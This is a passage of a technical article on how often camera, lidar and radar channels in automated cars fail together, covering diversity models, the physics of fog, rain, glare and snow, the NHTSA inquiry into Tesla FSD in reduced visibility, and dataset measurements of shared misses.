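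Most of this gain comes from the new channel's low sensitivity to fog. Two channels of the second kind would do even better, with a probability of about 0.000001 that both miss. But fog is the only hard condition in this example. Suppose the second kind also has trouble with pedestrians beside parked vans, which make up another 1% of inputs, always in clear air. The second kind misses these pedestrians with probability 0.1, while the first kind handles them as well as anything else in clear air.

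| Pair | Both miss, fog only | Both miss, fog and parked vans |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the first kind | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Two of the second kind | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| One of each | 0.0000021 | 0.0000022 |

The mixed pair is now about 46 times better than either matching pair, because each channel covers the other's main weakness. The probability that both its channels fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities, because fog raises the covariance, the vans lower it, and with these numbers the two effects happen to cancel. A developer who knows only some of a channel's weaknesses has good reason to prefer a mixed pair, even where a matching pair looks better on the known weaknesses.

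### Independence within each condition

In every version of the fog example, the channels fail independently within each condition, but their overall failures are dependent except in the case of that lucky cancellation. Showing that two channels fail independently in clear air and in fog therefore would not justify multiplying their overall failure probabilities.

Assuming that the channels fail independently within fog is also optimistic. Suppose half of the fog is light, with a miss probability of 0.02, and half is dense, with 0.18. The average in fog is still 0.1, but two channels of the first kind now both miss in 1.64% of foggy cases instead of 1%. Their joint miss probability across all conditions rises from 0.0001 to 0.000164. Any named condition will contain easier and harder cases like these.

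Littlewood and colleagues express this by splitting the joint failure probability into three terms: the product p_A·p_B, a covariance between conditions and an average covariance within them. Testing each channel separately in each condition is enough to estimate the first two terms. Together they equal

Σ P(A fails | condition) × P(B fails | condition) × P(condition).

They propose this sum as a claim limit, the lowest joint failure probability a developer should claim. The limit assumes that failures within a condition are positively correlated or independent, which they expect in most cases because a narrow class of inputs tends to cause similar problems for both design teams.

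They also apply this reasoning to design faults in systems that measure different physical quantities. A radar and a camera may react very differently to fog, while the networks that process their data may both struggle with a person lying on the road. Anyone claiming that such design faults are weakly correlated needs separate evidence.

### From the average pair to the pair in the car

Both models average over all the pairs that the development processes might have produced, but a safety case concerns the one pair installed in the car. In the example with four programs, the average joint failure probability was 0.0037, but hardly any pair is close to that figure. With probability 0.42, exactly one of the two teams writes program 4, and the two programs never fail together. With probability 0.36, both teams write program 2 or 3. The two programs then fail together with probability 0.0085,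 the same as the failure probability of either program alone, so the second program does not reduce the risk of failure.

Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, examined how to predict the reliability of a specific pair of systems. For two finished systems, the covariance between their yes/no failure records replaces the covariance between difficulty functions. The covariance between failure records can be negative even if both systems came from the same process.

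Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, provide real examples. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote new versions of the NASA program for redundant sensors. The researchers later ran all 34 versions on 100,000 random tests. Difficulty varied as the models assume. No version failed on any of the roughly 34,000 ordinary tests in which no further sensor broke down, while the 27,000 or so in which one did produced 1,687 failures. Only four versions failed at all, and three of them account for nearly all the failures:

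| Pair | Shared failures | Number predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| Versions 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Versions 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |

The versions shared 57 failures in total, close to the roughly 63 predicted if they failed independently. Yet one pair failed together three times as often as predicted, and another never did. Version 29 failed only in exceptional situations outside the ordinary sensor states, where version 22 rarely failed. Four failing versions are too few to test Eckhardt and Lee's prediction about averages, and version 34 was so badly written that it contained fixed answers for a particular test. Even so, the data show that a pooled figure reveals little about any one pair.

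Bishop reports an even wider spread between individual faults in the reactor protection programs, with some pairs coinciding far more often than independence predicts and others far less. Where the correlation was strongly negative, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so they could never both get the same bit wrong. Similarly, a channel that only reports phantoms and a channel that only misses objects are never both wrong about whether a given spot is occupied.

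The spread between pairs can also be a reason to use diversity. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but improves the value a developer can claim with 99% confidence tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. This would happen if the good versions all shared the same few faults while the bad versions' extra faults were scattered. Diversity would then mainly protect against having built an unusually bad system.

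### Random draws and a known mix of conditions

No project draws its teams at random from a population. Real teams may also influence each other, for instance when one team's question leads to a correction sent to all, and this can add dependence that the models leave out. But no two teams work in exactly the same way, so Littlewood and colleagues regard the single-process model as an extreme that real projects probably do not reach. They also considered θ practically impossible to estimate, since that would take many versions of the same program. This is less of an obstacle for neural networks, because a developer can train the same network twenty times from different random starting points and count how many miss a given pedestrian. That measures difficulty for one training process, but not for others the developer might have used.

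*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the earlier models as static and examines what happens as developers debug the versions. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may also become less diverse. Two perception networks could lose diversity in this way if their developers retrained both on the same collection of difficult scenes, because the remaining failures would tend to be on scenes missing from that collection.

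Eckhardt and Lee also assume that each input is drawn at random from a fixed mix, independently of the others. Successive camera frames are not independent, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame will usually be hard to see in the next. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a longer stretch of operation as one input. For a car, this could be a whole encounter with a pedestrian, from the moment the person comes into range until the car has passed.

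The fixed mix is harder to get around, because cars drive in different places and seasons. For the two channels of the first kind, changing only the share of fog gives:

| Share of fog | Both miss | Ratio to the independence prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 250 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 83 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 19 |

As fog becomes more common, the pair's failures look closer to independent, even though joint failures become fifty times more frequent. Neither the dependence nor the joint failure rate measured in a dry region applies in a foggy one, but the failure rates within each kind of weather do, provided that the fog is equally dense in both places and the developer knows how often it occurs.

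## What do fog, rain, glare and spray do to each sensor?

How often two channels fail in a given kind of weather depends first on how that weather affects their signals. Cameras and lidar both rely on light crossing the same air, while radar's much longer waves pass through some weather that blocks light.

### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets, typically 5 to 50 micrometres across, which scatter light out of its path. Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so the fraction left after d metres is

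T = e^(−αd).

The extinction coefficient α expresses how strongly the fog weakens light per metre.

For the camera, Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, use Koschmieder's model, a standard description of how objects fade in haze and fog. An object with brightness J, seen through d metres of fog, appears with brightness

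I = J·e^(−αd) + A·(1 − e^(−αd)),

where A is the brightness of the fog itself. The object's own light fades with distance, and daylight that the fog scatters towards the lens replaces it. Subtracting A from both sides gives

I − A = (J − A)·e^(−αd).

The contrast between the object and the fog behind it therefore shrinks by the same factor as the light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of this contrast remains. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, α is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 50 m, α is about 0.06 per metre.

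A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. At 50 m, where the camera keeps 5% of the contrast, the lidar receives e^(−2 × 0.06 × 50), or about 0.25%, of the energy it would receive in clear air.

The same coefficient works for both sensors because fog droplets are much larger than the wavelengths either sensor uses. Visible light has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, and most car lidars use about 0.9 or 1.5. Droplets that large remove light roughly in proportion to their cross-section, whatever the wavelength, so a lidar added to a camera has nearly the same loss per metre of fog as the camera. In thin haze the particles are smaller, and near-infrared light gets through somewhat better than visible light.

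Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres at 77 GHz, more than a hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet. Droplets that small scatter almost none of the wave and absorb a little of it, in proportion to the total amount of water. Suppose the fog holds half a gram of water per cubic metre in droplets 25 micrometres across. This gives the 0.06 per metre used above for light. The standard formula for absorption by small droplets gives about 0.0004 per metre for radar at 10°C, or 1.6 decibels per kilometre, which is roughly 160 times less. The table shows what each sensor keeps in this fog, compared with clear air:

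| Distance to the object | Camera: contrast | Lidar: returned energy | Radar: returned energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 99% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% | 98% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 96% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 93% |

These values are calculated, and the radar column depends on the assumed amount of water. If the same amount of water formed droplets half as wide, visibility would drop to 25 m but the radar's losses would not change. Visibility is therefore a fairly good indicator of how much the droplets affect a camera or a lidar, but a poor one for a radar.

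A lidar can tolerate large losses at short range because its echoes are strong there. Even in clear air, the returned energy falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a certain object at 150 m on a clear day would detect it up to about 28 m in this fog, where e^(−0.12r)/r² has dropped to the clear-air limit of 1/150². A laser ten times as powerful would extend the clear-air range to 474 m but the range in fog only to about 41 m.

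A camera network that needs a fifth of the original contrast would lose the object beyond about 27 m. The two limits are close because of the numbers chosen, but both shrink as the fog thickens. A car travelling at 80 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 46 m to stop, so both channels would report a pedestrian too late. A radar that reaches 250 m in clear air would still reach about 240 m in this fog.

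Fog also produces false returns, because some droplets scatter laser light straight back to the lidar. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this backscatter alongside attenuation as a characteristic weakness of lidar. Fog echoes are strongest close to the sensor, so software that ignores weak, close echoes removes many of the false returns, but it may also remove echoes from a pedestrian in dark clothes. In a camera image, fog appears as a grey veil, which is less likely to look like a solid object at a particular distance. Fog can therefore make camera and lidar miss the same objects (raising r_m) without making them report the same false objects (leaving r_f low).

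### Rain

In rain of 25 millimetres per hour, each cubic metre of air holds about one gram of water, twice as much as in the example fog. The rain still blocks much less light, because its drops are around 2 millimetres across and the same amount of water blocks much less light in large drops than in small ones. For drops of that size, α is about 0.0015 per metre, a fortieth of the value in the fog. A lidar would receive about 86% of the energy that an object 50 m away would return in clear air.

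Radar loses part of its advantage in rain because raindrops are close to its wavelength in size and scatter it much more effectively than fog droplets do. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which rain of 150 millimetres per hour roughly halved a radar's detection range. Rain also sends back echoes of its own, called clutter. They give the ratio between the power returned by the target and the power returned by the rain as

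S_target / S_rain = 8σ_t / (τ·c·θ²·π·r²·σ_i).

σ_t measures how strongly the target reflects, σ_i how strongly the rain does, τ is the length of the radar pulse, c the speed of light, θ the width of the beam and r the distance. Transmitted power does not appear in the formula because a stronger pulse also strengthens the rain's echo. The ratio falls to a quarter when the distance doubles because the widening beam takes in more rain. If a pedestrian reflects a tenth as much as a car, the ratio for the pedestrian falls to the same level at about a third of the distance. A radar that still tracks the lorry ahead in a downpour may therefore no longer detect a pedestrian.

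To measure the effects, Li and colleagues drove a car through an outdoor rain plant in St. Valentin, Austria. Nozzles over a 100-metre stretch of road produced rain of 25 or 100 millimetres per hour. The car carried a Mobileye camera, a Continental radar and a 16-beam RoboSense lidar, and its wipers were on. In about 280 runs, it followed, approached or was overtaken by other vehicles. Each sensor reported how far to the left or right those vehicles were, and the researchers compared this lateral position with that from a more precise reference system on the car's roof. The table gives the interquartile range of the errors in metres, which is the width of the band containing the middle half of them:

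| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.154 | 0.222 | 0.334 |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 0.201 | 0.253 | 0.350 |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 0.238 | 0.378 | 0.359 |
| Night with street lighting, dry | 0.140 | 0.172 | 0.320 |
| Night with street lighting, 25 mm/h | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.328 |

In the heaviest rain, the spread grew by 55% for the camera, 70% for the lidar and 7% for the radar. The number of outliers in the lidar's errors rose from 115 to 288. The camera and lidar degraded together while the radar hardly changed, as expected from the physics.

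However, the radar was less accurate to begin with. Its average lateral error was 0.45 m at close range in dry weather and 1.46 m over all distances, enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane. In heavy rain, such a radar can still serve as an independent channel for detecting an object ahead, but it is poor at determining whether the object is in the vehicle's own lane.

The experiment probably understates what rain does. It measured position errors only for vehicles the sensors had detected, so it doesn't show how often they missed one. The wet stretch was too short to test long distances, where the losses accumulate. The vehicles were also much larger targets than a pedestrian.

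During the day, moderate rain barely changed the number of radar outliers (109, compared with 113 in dry conditions), but at night, rain of the same intensity raised it from 102 to 196. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to echoes from the rain, but darkness does not affect radar, so rain alone does not explain why the increase appeared only at night. The night runs may have differed in some other way. The reference system was driving through the same rain, and an error in it would appear as an error in all three sensors. Camera and lidar outliers also increased in those runs, which is consistent with a reference error.

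### Wet roads, wet covers and spray

Rain also leaves a film of water on the road, which reflects headlights and sky and can hide lane markings from a camera. In the Austrian tests, the camera's average error in locating vehicles was 0.019 m on a dry road and 0.111 m on a wet road with no rain falling, its worst result in any condition. The lidar's average error rose only from 0.015 m to 0.021 m. Vehicles still reflect the laser well in these conditions, but the wet road reflects much of the light forwards, away from the sensor. A lidar that finds lane markings by their brightness can therefore lose them on the same wet surface as the camera.

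Water on a sensor's cover can do more harm than water in the air. *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022) describes tests in which the American Automobile Association (AAA) mounted a high-pressure water jet on the roofs of production cars and sprayed the windscreen in front of their cameras. The cars hit a stationary dummy vehicle in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and lane keeping was ineffective in 69% of runs at 72 km/h. None of the cars warned that the water was impairing the system. Because the test track was otherwise dry, the tests isolate the effect of a wet windscreen, but the jet may not match natural rain. According to an AAA engineer, the camera can also briefly lose the lane markings as a wiper blade passes in front of it.

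Opinions differ on how much rain degrades lidar. Mark Sandoval of Ouster, a lidar manufacturer, told Grant that droplets on the sensor do not obscure its signal. Valentina Donzella's group at the University of Warwick tested lidars at several rain intensities in a vehicle simulator, and she described false detections from raindrops and a shorter range. The Austrian results support Donzella more than Sandoval, but they come from one manufacturer's 16-beam unit, which cannot represent every lidar. A wide receiving aperture helps against a single drop, which covers only part of it, but helps less when rain fills the air or wets the whole cover.

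Radar waves pass through plastic, so manufacturers often hide the sensor behind a bumper or badge. Dry plastic weakens the signal only slightly, but water strongly absorbs millimetre waves. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a film of water on a radar's cover caused considerable signal loss. Wet covers can therefore affect the camera, lidar and radar at the same time, because water bends and scatters light on its way to the first two and absorbs and reflects the radar's waves.

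Road spray combines several of these effects. Tyres throw up a cloud of drops that follows the vehicle ahead, so it is densest where the car behind most needs a clear view. The camera and lidar both have to sense through the cloud, and the lidar may report it as a separate object or as part of the vehicle. Because the cloud moves with the traffic, software cannot reject it by its motion alone. Spray also persists after the rain stops, and it carries dirt and salt onto the car behind. The AAA's jet wetted the windscreen but did not reproduce the cloud.

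### Low sun

A camera has to record a bright sky and a shaded road in the same image. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts the necessary dynamic range at 120 decibels or more. At 120 decibels, the brightest detail an image sensor can record is a million times brighter than the darkest. One current sensor reaches 120 to 140 decibels by combining exposures of different lengths. A pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can record, and saturated parts of the image turn a uniform white.

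Light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen brightens the picture and lowers its contrast, and a wide dynamic range does not remove it. If a pedestrian has a brightness of 100 and the background 150, in arbitrary units, the pedestrian is 33% darker than the background. If scattered sunlight adds 1,000 to both, the values become 1,100 and 1,150. The pedestrian is then only 4% darker and hard to find, even if no pixel saturates.

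Many traffic lights and brake lights use LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice, and a very short camera exposure can fall entirely within the dark part of the cycle. According to the survey, a camera without a countermeasure can systematically miss lit signals. Neither lidar nor radar can read the colour of a traffic light, so adding either one does not give the car a second channel for this task.

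Sunlight also contains near-infrared light at lidar wavelengths. An ordinary pulsed lidar filters out most other light, but some sunlight gets through and adds noise that hides weak echoes. The noise from a steady background grows with the square root of its brightness. If sunlight is the main source of noise, a hundredfold increase in sunlight makes the noise ten times stronger and cuts the lidar's range to about a third. This happens mostly in directions close to the sun, where the camera also struggles, so a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun is harder for both sensors to detect.

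FMCW lidar avoids most interference from sunlight. It emits continuous laser light of changing frequency and mixes the echo with a copy of the outgoing light, which sunlight doesn't match. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes the method as immune to background sunlight but still more expensive. Replacing a pulsed lidar with an FMCW one would make the camera and lidar less likely to fail together in low sun, but not in fog, which weakens the laser light from both types of lidar.

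The sun emits very little at 77 GHz compared with a radar's own signal, so for practical purposes glare does not affect radar. Glare can still affect whether the car brakes if the car brakes only when the camera confirms what the radar has found.

### Snow, ice and dirt

Snow in the air scatters light much as rain and fog do. On the ground, it covers lane markings and can reflect enough light to dazzle a camera. Grant reports that Phil Magney of VSI Labs, which tests automated driving in Minnesota winters, also described ice building up on sensor apertures. An iced-over camera or lidar detects almost nothing at any distance, even when the air is clear.

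Dry snow and ice absorb little at radar wavelengths, but slush absorbs a great deal. A cover heater may therefore weaken the radar signal for a few minutes, until the melted snow runs off.

Where sensors are mounted affects how often they are blocked at the same time. Car makers commonly put cameras behind the windscreen, where the wipers keep their view clear. Two cameras there share one pane of glass and one wiper system, so a frozen wiper or a splash of mud can block both. Magney pointed out that lidars and thermal cameras cannot sit behind windscreens with UV protection, so the wipers can't clean them. But they have their own outer surfaces, which may not freeze or get dirty at the same time as the windscreen. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has tested hardware that removes water and debris from its sensors without relying on the windscreen.

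One lorry can spray salt and slush over the whole front of a car, so blockages are not independent even when the sensors have separate covers. Suppose each of two sensors is blind for 1 minute in 1,000 of winter driving, and half of each sensor's blind minutes come from splashes that block both. Both sensors are then blind at the same time for at least 1 minute in 2,000, compared with 1 minute in a million if the blockages were independent.

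A blocked sensor cover usually stays blocked for some time, so the car has a chance to detect the blockage and slow down. Fog and glare are harder to detect because the image may look plausible even when the vehicle ahead is missing from it.

### The US inquiry into reduced visibility

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how poor visibility affects Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Each car has several cameras, but fog or glare affects all of them by the same mechanism. To compensate, Tesla developed a safety monitor for the main driving system, software that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver.

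NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first phase of the investigation, which began in October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update to the monitoring software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes went unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data and labelling.

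On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA (2026) opened the analysis to examine whether the system detects degradation and alerts the driver early enough to respond. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

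In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those figures could be compared directly with the calculated ranges above. NHTSA also asks for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, and about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The letter's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can clear, such as ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may deal with.

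Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the request about what Tesla has done to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up in return. The trade-off matters because a higher detection threshold prevents phantom braking but makes the system miss more objects. Digital Trends still described the inquiry as under way in October 2026.

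Tesla has said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. Working from the sensor's unprocessed readings could help recover small differences in brightness, like the 4% in the example above, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels or light that fog has scattered away. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the update or when they had received it.

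The nine crashes point to a weakness in using a monitor as a substitute for a second kind of sensor. If the monitor judges visibility from the same camera images as the driving network, whatever hides the vehicle ahead can also keep the monitor from detecting the problem, which is a common-cause failure. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these crashes without knowing the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility, and they do not show that radar would have prevented any particular crash.

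### Which sensors share a mechanism

The table covers ordinary pulsed lidar and 77 GHz radar. When two sensors share a mechanism, one physical effect weakens both, so their failures are likely to coincide. How often they coincide depends on how severe the condition is and how well the networks handle it. Measuring this requires simultaneous recordings from several sensors.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Pairs that share a mechanism |
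|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses energy on both legs; false returns from droplets | Very small loss | Camera–lidar: droplets scatter light |
| Falling rain | Loses some contrast | Loses some energy; false returns from drops | Some loss; clutter | All pairs: drops scatter the signal. Lidar–radar also share false echoes |
| Wet road | Reflections hide lane markings | Weak returns from the road surface | Little effect on detecting vehicles | Camera–lidar: mirror-like reflection |
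| Road spray | Cloud hides the vehicle ahead | Cloud hides the vehicle or looks like an object | Probably less affected | Camera–lidar: drops scatter light |
| Water on covers | Blurred or distorted image | Bent or scattered beam | Absorption and reflection by the film | Camera–lidar: water bends light. Radar shares the cause but not the mechanism |
| Low sun | Saturation and scattered light | More background noise | Practically none | Camera–lidar: sunlight enters the receiver |
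| Snow, ice or dirt on covers | Blocked view | Blocked beam | Strong loss from slush, little from dry snow | Camera–lidar: opaque layer. All pairs if slush covers the whole front |

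## How often do camera, lidar and radar fail together?

Measuring how often the sensors fail together requires a record, for every real object, of which channels detected it and which missed it. For two channels, these records fill a two-by-two table, ideally a separate one for each kind of weather. Three channels need eight cells, because the tables for the three pairs do not determine how often all three fail. For example, if each pair jointly misses 10 objects in 1,000, all three channels could miss 10 objects, if every pair misses the same ones, or none, if the pairs miss 30 different ones.

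Published tests usually give each detector's accuracy by weather instead, and nobody can reconstruct the table from that. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians on foggy roads, and a camera channel and a lidar channel each find 80 of them:

| | Both find | Only camera finds | Only lidar finds | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses shared | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Misses independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
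| No misses shared | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Both channels are 80% accurate in every row, but a car that acts when either channel reports a pedestrian misses anywhere from 0 to 20 pedestrians. In general, if channel A misses a share m_A of the objects and channel B misses a share m_B, the share that both miss can be anywhere from max(0, m_A + m_B − 1) to min(m_A, m_B).

Average precision (AP), the usual measure of accuracy, is even less like the entries in the table. To calculate it, researchers lower the detection threshold step by step and record the share of real objects the detector finds (recall) and the share of its detections that are correct (precision). AP is the precision averaged over the whole range of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector can therefore lose points by missing objects or by reporting objects that aren't there. The score also depends on how closely a predicted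 box must match the labelled one to count as correct. Researchers usually measure this match by overlap, which is the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the total they cover.

### Camera and lidar on the same objects

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) includes a two-by-two table of how many objects were found by both a camera-only and a lidar-only detector, by just one of them, or by neither. The detectors ran separately on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from cars with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, and were checked against 187,544 labelled objects. An object counted as found if a predicted box overlapped it by more than 0.3, seen from above.

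| | Lidar finds | Lidar misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera finds | 37.8% | 8.6% | 46.4% |
| Camera misses | 22.4% | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Total | 60.2% | 39.8% | 100% |

Both detectors missed the same 31.2% of the objects, compared with 21.3% expected if their misses were independent (0.536 × 0.398). The failure correlation is 0.40. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed and 19% of those the camera detector found. Adding the camera to the lidar raises the share of objects found by at least one detector by 8.6 percentage points, less than half the 18.5 points expected if the misses were independent.

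The table bears on an argument by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but argue that the camera then tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to report ghost objects. They therefore assume that the probability of a joint miss is at most c times the product of the separate probabilities, for some modest c. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, also expected only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar, but had no data on it and called for research. Cameras and lidars do tend to fail differently in such weather, but both can still miss the same object.

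In Cao and colleagues' data, c is only 1.46, partly because the camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects. Two channels cannot both miss an object more often than either one does, so c could not have exceeded 1/0.536, or 1.87. At low miss rates the limit is far higher. If both channels missed 1 object in 10,000 and the correlation stayed at 0.40, c would be about 4,000. The correlation might not stay the same, so neither the measured c nor the measured correlation can be assumed to hold for a much better system.

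The overlap varies with distance and with the type of object. The last two columns follow from the published percentages:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
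| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Traffic cones | 53.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 29.4% | 0.37 |

Both detectors do worse at long range, which alone would produce some dependence. The percentages imply that about 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects fall into the four distance bands. If the detectors missed objects independently within each band, their joint miss rate would be about 24% overall. Distance explains only about a quarter of the gap between 21.3% and 31.2%. With distance bands as the conditions, the claim limit that Littlewood and colleagues proposed is also about 24%. A developer who treated that limit as the actual joint miss rate would understate the rate by about a quarter.

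### Shared misses in ordinary weather

Most of the joint misses in nuScenes probably have little to do with bad weather, because the recordings include rain but no fog or snow. Cao and colleagues analysed the misses by the properties of each object, not by weather or lighting. They found that distance and the number of lidar points on the object explain more of the joint misses together than separately. When a pedestrian was far away and had few lidar points, both detectors missed the person in 82% of cases.

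An object that is distant, small or partly hidden gets few lidar points and looks small or incomplete in the camera image, so objects that are hard for lidar are often hard for the camera too. Complete occlusion hides an object from both. Lost cargo and other debris on the road can also be hard to detect. A strip of black tyre tread on dark asphalt has little contrast in an image, reflects little laser light, and may lie too low for a radar to separate it from the road. Cao and colleagues had too few examples of rare objects to draw conclusions about them.

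The two sensors also compensate for each other in these data. 16.8% of the traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. Small objects catch few laser pulses but can still cover enough pixels to be recognisable, especially 10 to 30 metres away. Trucks return plenty of laser light even at long range, and 24.2% of them were found only by the lidar detector. The lidar's advantage over the camera was larger behind the car than in front. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because the rear camera's wider lens spreads the same number of pixels over more of the scene.

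The miss rates are high partly because the test is strict. If a camera detector misjudges the distance to a car 50 metres away by 10%, it places the box five metres off. The predicted and labelled boxes may then not overlap, in which case the test records a miss even though the camera detected the car. The table also counts each frame separately, so a pedestrian missed in one frame and detected in the next still adds a miss.

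Some of the joint misses come from the networks rather than the sensors. When Cao and colleagues replaced an older camera detector with their main one, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found rose from 6.4% to 13.7%. The images were the same, so they already contained enough information to find the additional pedestrians. Both detectors also learned from nuScenes labels, which may have given them some errors in common.

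### Joint losses in fog and snow

Cao and colleagues give no comparable table for radar or for bad weather. The nearest evidence comes from *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022), a dataset of 35,000 frames recorded in South Korea. The car carried four stereo cameras, two lidars on the roof and a radar that also measures height. Much of the bad-weather driving took place in Gangwon, the country's snowiest province. An earlier dataset, RADIATE, also covers fog, rain and snow, but it has a coarser 32-channel lidar and marks objects only with boxes drawn from above.

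Heavy snow covered the K-Radar car's front camera, lidar and radar after five minutes of driving. The camera and lidar lost most of their view at the same time, while the radar kept working. All the sensors were waterproof, so this was not a hardware fault. Paek and colleagues suggest measures such as a wiper for the lidar, which would reduce the shared blockage without changing the sensors.

If camera and lidar lose the same objects in bad weather, adding a camera to a lidar should help little in those conditions. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) lists K-Radar scores for two versions of the detector TED, one using lidar alone and one using lidar and camera. Adding the camera raised the AP for cars by 2.9 points in normal weather, 1.7 in fog, 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in sleet, but lowered it by 0.4 in heavy snow. This pattern is consistent with both sensors losing the same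 objects, but it could also mean that the detector used the camera badly.

In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by how much of the camera image was usable. The image was clear in 21, partly blocked in 28, and completely blocked by snow, rain or fog in 9, with no objects visible. They then tested two networks that use only lidar and radar. The networks scored 18 and 30 points lower for cars in the fully blocked sequences than in the clear ones.

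The blocked camera could not have caused this drop, because neither network used it. In the blocked sequences, a camera channel would have missed everything, so the car would have relied entirely on sensors that were also performing worse. The size of the drop is less certain, because the sequences were recorded on different roads with different traffic, and an AP score doesn't distinguish missed cars from false detections.

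Other results from the same work suggest that lidar stays useful in bad weather. Park and colleagues added lidar to two camera-radar networks. One gained 31 points in normal weather and 9 in heavy snow, while the other gained 15 in both. In fog, both gained about 20 points. The benefit of a third sensor depends heavily on the network. K-Radar's results are grouped by type of weather rather than by visibility, so its fog may have been thinner than the fog in the earlier calculated example.

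K-Radar's labels can also make joint misses look rarer than they are. Paek and colleagues' annotators drew the boxes in the lidar data, where shapes are easiest to recognise, and used the radar image for objects missing from the lidar. An object that left no clear trace in either would have no label, so no test on K-Radar could count it as missed. Such omissions are most likely in the worst weather. A reference that does not depend on the tested sensors, such as satellite positioning on the target vehicles, would avoid this problem.

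### What radar and thermal cameras recover

Radar makes up for much of what the other two sensors lose, at least for vehicles. Leitgeb and colleagues compared their radar-only network, RADE-Net, with published results for other detectors on K-Radar. These are AP scores for cars up to 72 metres ahead:

| Weather | Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | Radar (RADE-Net) |
|---|---|---|---|
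| Normal | 81.8 | 84.5 | 60.7 |
| Rain | 47.1 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 53.3 | 85.4 |
| Sleet | 46.9 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Light snow | 54.8 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| Heavy snow | 37.2 | 44.9 | 67.6 |

If the AP scores in fog were shares of cars found, the radar would have found at least 37 in every 100 that the lidar missed. AP also depends on false detections, so 37 is not a strict minimum, but the radar very likely found many cars that the lidar missed. In normal weather, the radar does worse than the lidar.

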